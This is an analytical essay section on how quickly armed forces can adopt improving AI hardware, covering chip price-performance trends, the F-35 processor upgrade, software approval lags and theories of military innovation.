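None of the four documents sets out its reasoning step by step, but all of them need four premises to get from better chips to changed armed forces:

1. Hardware keeps improving.
2. Armed forces obtain the new hardware.
3. It fits their aircraft, vehicles and networks.
4. They reorganise to use it.

If each of the four premises had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding by a given date, the chance of all four holding would be only 41 per cent. In practice adoption is a matter of degree, and some uses of AI hardly depend on the first premise.

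### Will hardware keep improving?

Estimates of how long price-performance takes to double vary. Scharre uses 2.1 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 2.9, while Lohn and Musser allow for two to four years. Over a 20-year forecast, a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much computing if price-performance doubles every two years, but only 32 times as much if it doubles every four. O'Hanlon's three grades are too coarse to reflect this difference.

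Whether computing per dollar doubles every two years or every four hardly matters for the small detectors on attack drones, because a $249 computer already has more capacity than they need. It matters much more for language models. Giving each of the Pentagon's three million staff an agent that works around the clock would cost about $77 billion at 2026 prices, under the earlier assumptions for long inputs. That cost would fall to $10 billion in about 2032 with a two-year doubling, or about 2038 with a four-year doubling. Both dates are probably too early, because buildings and power supplies will not get cheaper as fast as chips.

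Better algorithms could bring the date forward by much more. If they cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, the $77 billion would fall to $10 billion in less than two years without any improvement in hardware. The Pentagon would save that money only if it kept using models of the same ability, but the 30-day rule commits it to the newest ones.

### Can armed forces obtain it?

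In 2024, Scharre thought that large companies could probably spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, and that only governments had historically spent more on a technology project. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, though this includes the cost of serving customers. The Pentagon therefore no longer has far more money than the buyers it bids against. Its plan for new data centres, AI Arsenal, still had no assured funding in December 2026.

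Private investment helps where the armed forces can use ordinary commercial data centres. GenAI.mil has received a Google model on the day Google released it, so the Pentagon can meet the 30-day rule on unclassified networks. On a secret network, it can do so only if suitable chips are already in place. If a new model needs new chips, the Pentagon would have to order them months before the model's release.

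In the same strategy, the Department of War ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days, which makes the rule harder to meet. Its dispute with Anthropic was over these terms. If the department excludes a leading developer, it can't always have the latest models, however many chips it owns.

### Does it fit? The F-35's new processor

The F-35 fighter shows how slowly a new processor can reach a weapon. In September 2018 its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, chose Harris Corporation to make a new central processor with 25 times the computing power of the old one. The processor is part of an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, which also includes more memory and a new cockpit display. Lockheed planned to deliver the first upgraded aircraft in 2023.

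The upgrade's software was late, so the Pentagon refused to accept new aircraft with the upgrade from July 2023 to July 2024. The software was still incomplete when deliveries resumed, and at first pilots could use those aircraft only for training.

Five years and ten months passed between the choice of supplier and the first accepted aircraft. The publicized delay accounts for only about a sixth of that. Most of the time was in the original plan, because engineers have to design a processor to fit the aircraft's space, power and cooling limits, then test it with the software that controls sensors and weapons. Faster progress in chips would not have shortened this work.

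An upgrade of this kind also comes in one large jump. A 25-fold increase equals more than nine years of progress at a rate of one doubling every two years. The aircraft then keeps the same processor for years while civilian hardware improves.

Cheap attack drones largely avoid the problem, because each is used for only one attack and its replacement can carry a newer off-the-shelf computer. The fielding lag therefore depends as much on how long a weapon stays in use as on how quickly officials work.

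Military networks also lag because officials have to approve new software. Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, finds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Even after the Army approves a model for its office network, it has to assess the model again before soldiers can use it on field devices. If the Air Force has certified a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy does not have to review the evidence before testing a similar program for ships.

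The January 2026 strategy creates a monthly board that can waive some requirements. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles only after they arise, and proposes a standing certification system that all the services would accept. Congress added requirements in the defence act of December 2025, which calls for a security policy that covers threats such as tampering with models, and for a team to set common testing standards. These checks may prevent serious failures, but the services have to fit them into the same 30 days.

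### The arithmetic of lag

If price-performance doubles every T years, hardware that is L years old gives this share of the performance per dollar of new hardware:

2^(−L/T)

| Age of the hardware | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35% | 59% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% |
| 5 years 10 months, as with the F-35 upgrade | 13% | 36% |
| 10 years | 3% | 18% |

The F-35 row only illustrates the length of the delay, since the trend describes commercial AI chips and not processors for fighter aircraft.

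Slower progress has two effects on a military forecast. Suppose a force always uses five-year-old hardware. The next table shows performance per dollar in 2036, with new civilian hardware in 2026 counted as 1.

| | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| New civilian hardware in 2036 | 32 | 5.7 |
| The force's hardware in 2036 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Civilian lead | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

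With slower progress, the force has less than half the computing power per dollar in 2036 that it would otherwise have. But it is much closer to civilian users on that measure, because its old hardware has fallen less far behind new hardware.

The same applies between rival armies. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, an army that takes three years to field hardware gets twice the performance per dollar of one that takes five. With a four-year doubling time, its advantage is only 1.4-fold. The Department of War argues that "speed wins" in military AI, and for hardware that argument is stronger the faster chips improve.

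The strategy would address ageing equipment through modular design, which would let the services replace components at "commercial velocity". If a processor takes three years to field and then stays in service for ten, its average age in service is eight years. Replacing it every two years cuts that average to four. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, hardware of the average age would then give 25 per cent of current performance per dollar instead of 6, a fourfold gain. If it doubles every four years, the figure would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, a twofold gain, so modular design is worth less when progress is slow.

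These percentages describe value for money, so a rich military can make up for old chips in a data centre by buying more of them, but not in a drone or an aircraft, which has no room or power for extra processors.

Better algorithms also offset part of the lag. Scharre estimated that companies limited to older chips by export controls would face a roughly tenfold cost penalty for training by 2027. He also assumed that algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months, which would offset a tenfold penalty in about 28 months. This agrees with his conclusion that such companies would be only two to three years behind. An armed force with old hardware is in a similar position, but better algorithms can offset its penalty only if developers publish their methods or the force can get them some other way.

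A delay in approving models may sacrifice more performance than an equal delay in replacing chips. METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. At that pace, a model approved after 30 days has 83 per cent of the newest model's time horizon, and one approved after six months has 31 per cent. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, six-month-old chips provide 84 per cent of the current level. METR's measure exaggerates how much models differ in ordinary work, so the loss from slow approval is probably smaller, but the comparison supports the strategy's emphasis on approving software quickly.

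### Why some armed forces adopt and others do not

The last premise is the hardest to forecast. O'Hanlon found that he could predict inventions better than he could predict how armed forces would use them. Cheap processors helped American forces adopt drones successfully, but they also left weapons open to cyberattack because the forces connected computers to almost everything without protecting them well.

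Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Civilian uses reduce the money needed, because companies share the cost of development. Change is easier for organisations that experiment, define their main task broadly and are too young to have fixed habits.

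Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation, so the main obstacles were money and technical skill. The theory predicts that newer and more flexible forces will gain on established powers when an innovation is cheap but disruptive.

The theory implies that some military uses of AI should spread faster than others. Final guidance on an attack drone costs little and changes the pilot's job only slightly, so it should spread quickly, as it has in Ukraine and Russia. Agents that plan operations or sort intelligence need costly data centres. They also take over work that existing procedures assign to particular officers, so they should spread slowly in a large, old institution even after chips become cheap.

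NSCAI found that most service members used their powerful computers only for presentations, spreadsheets and email, and that the Pentagon's budget process had hardly changed since 1961. It argued that American forces would be at a disadvantage even with good technology unless they adopted new ways of fighting. If NSCAI was right, faster processors would not have increased adoption much in 2021, because service members were not using the computing power they already had.

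Two older theories differ on what makes such an institution change. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces innovate when an outside threat leads civilian leaders to intervene. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave more weight to senior officers who create promotion paths for younger officers with new skills, so that peacetime change takes as long as a career.

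The January 2026 strategy mostly follows Posen's approach. In it, a civilian leader tells the services to weigh risks as if they were at war, and has officials review the funding of exercises that make no serious use of AI. The strategy's section on talent covers hiring and pay but not promotion. NSCAI's 2021 plan was closer to Rosen's approach. It proposed reserving posts for officers trained in new technology and creating a qualification modelled on the one for service in joint commands.

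The strategy also ties future funding to measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Use is much easier to measure than benefit, so commands may be tempted to increase their token use. More than a million people opened a chatbot on GenAI.mil within months, but use can grow that much without any unit changing how it plans or fights.

Evidence from the wars of the 2020s can't yet settle which theory is right. Ukraine adopted AI guidance within about two years, as Horowitz's theory predicts for cheap technology that requires little reorganisation. But Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, which Posen would expect to produce the same result. A better test would be whether armies at peace adopt the same guidance as quickly.
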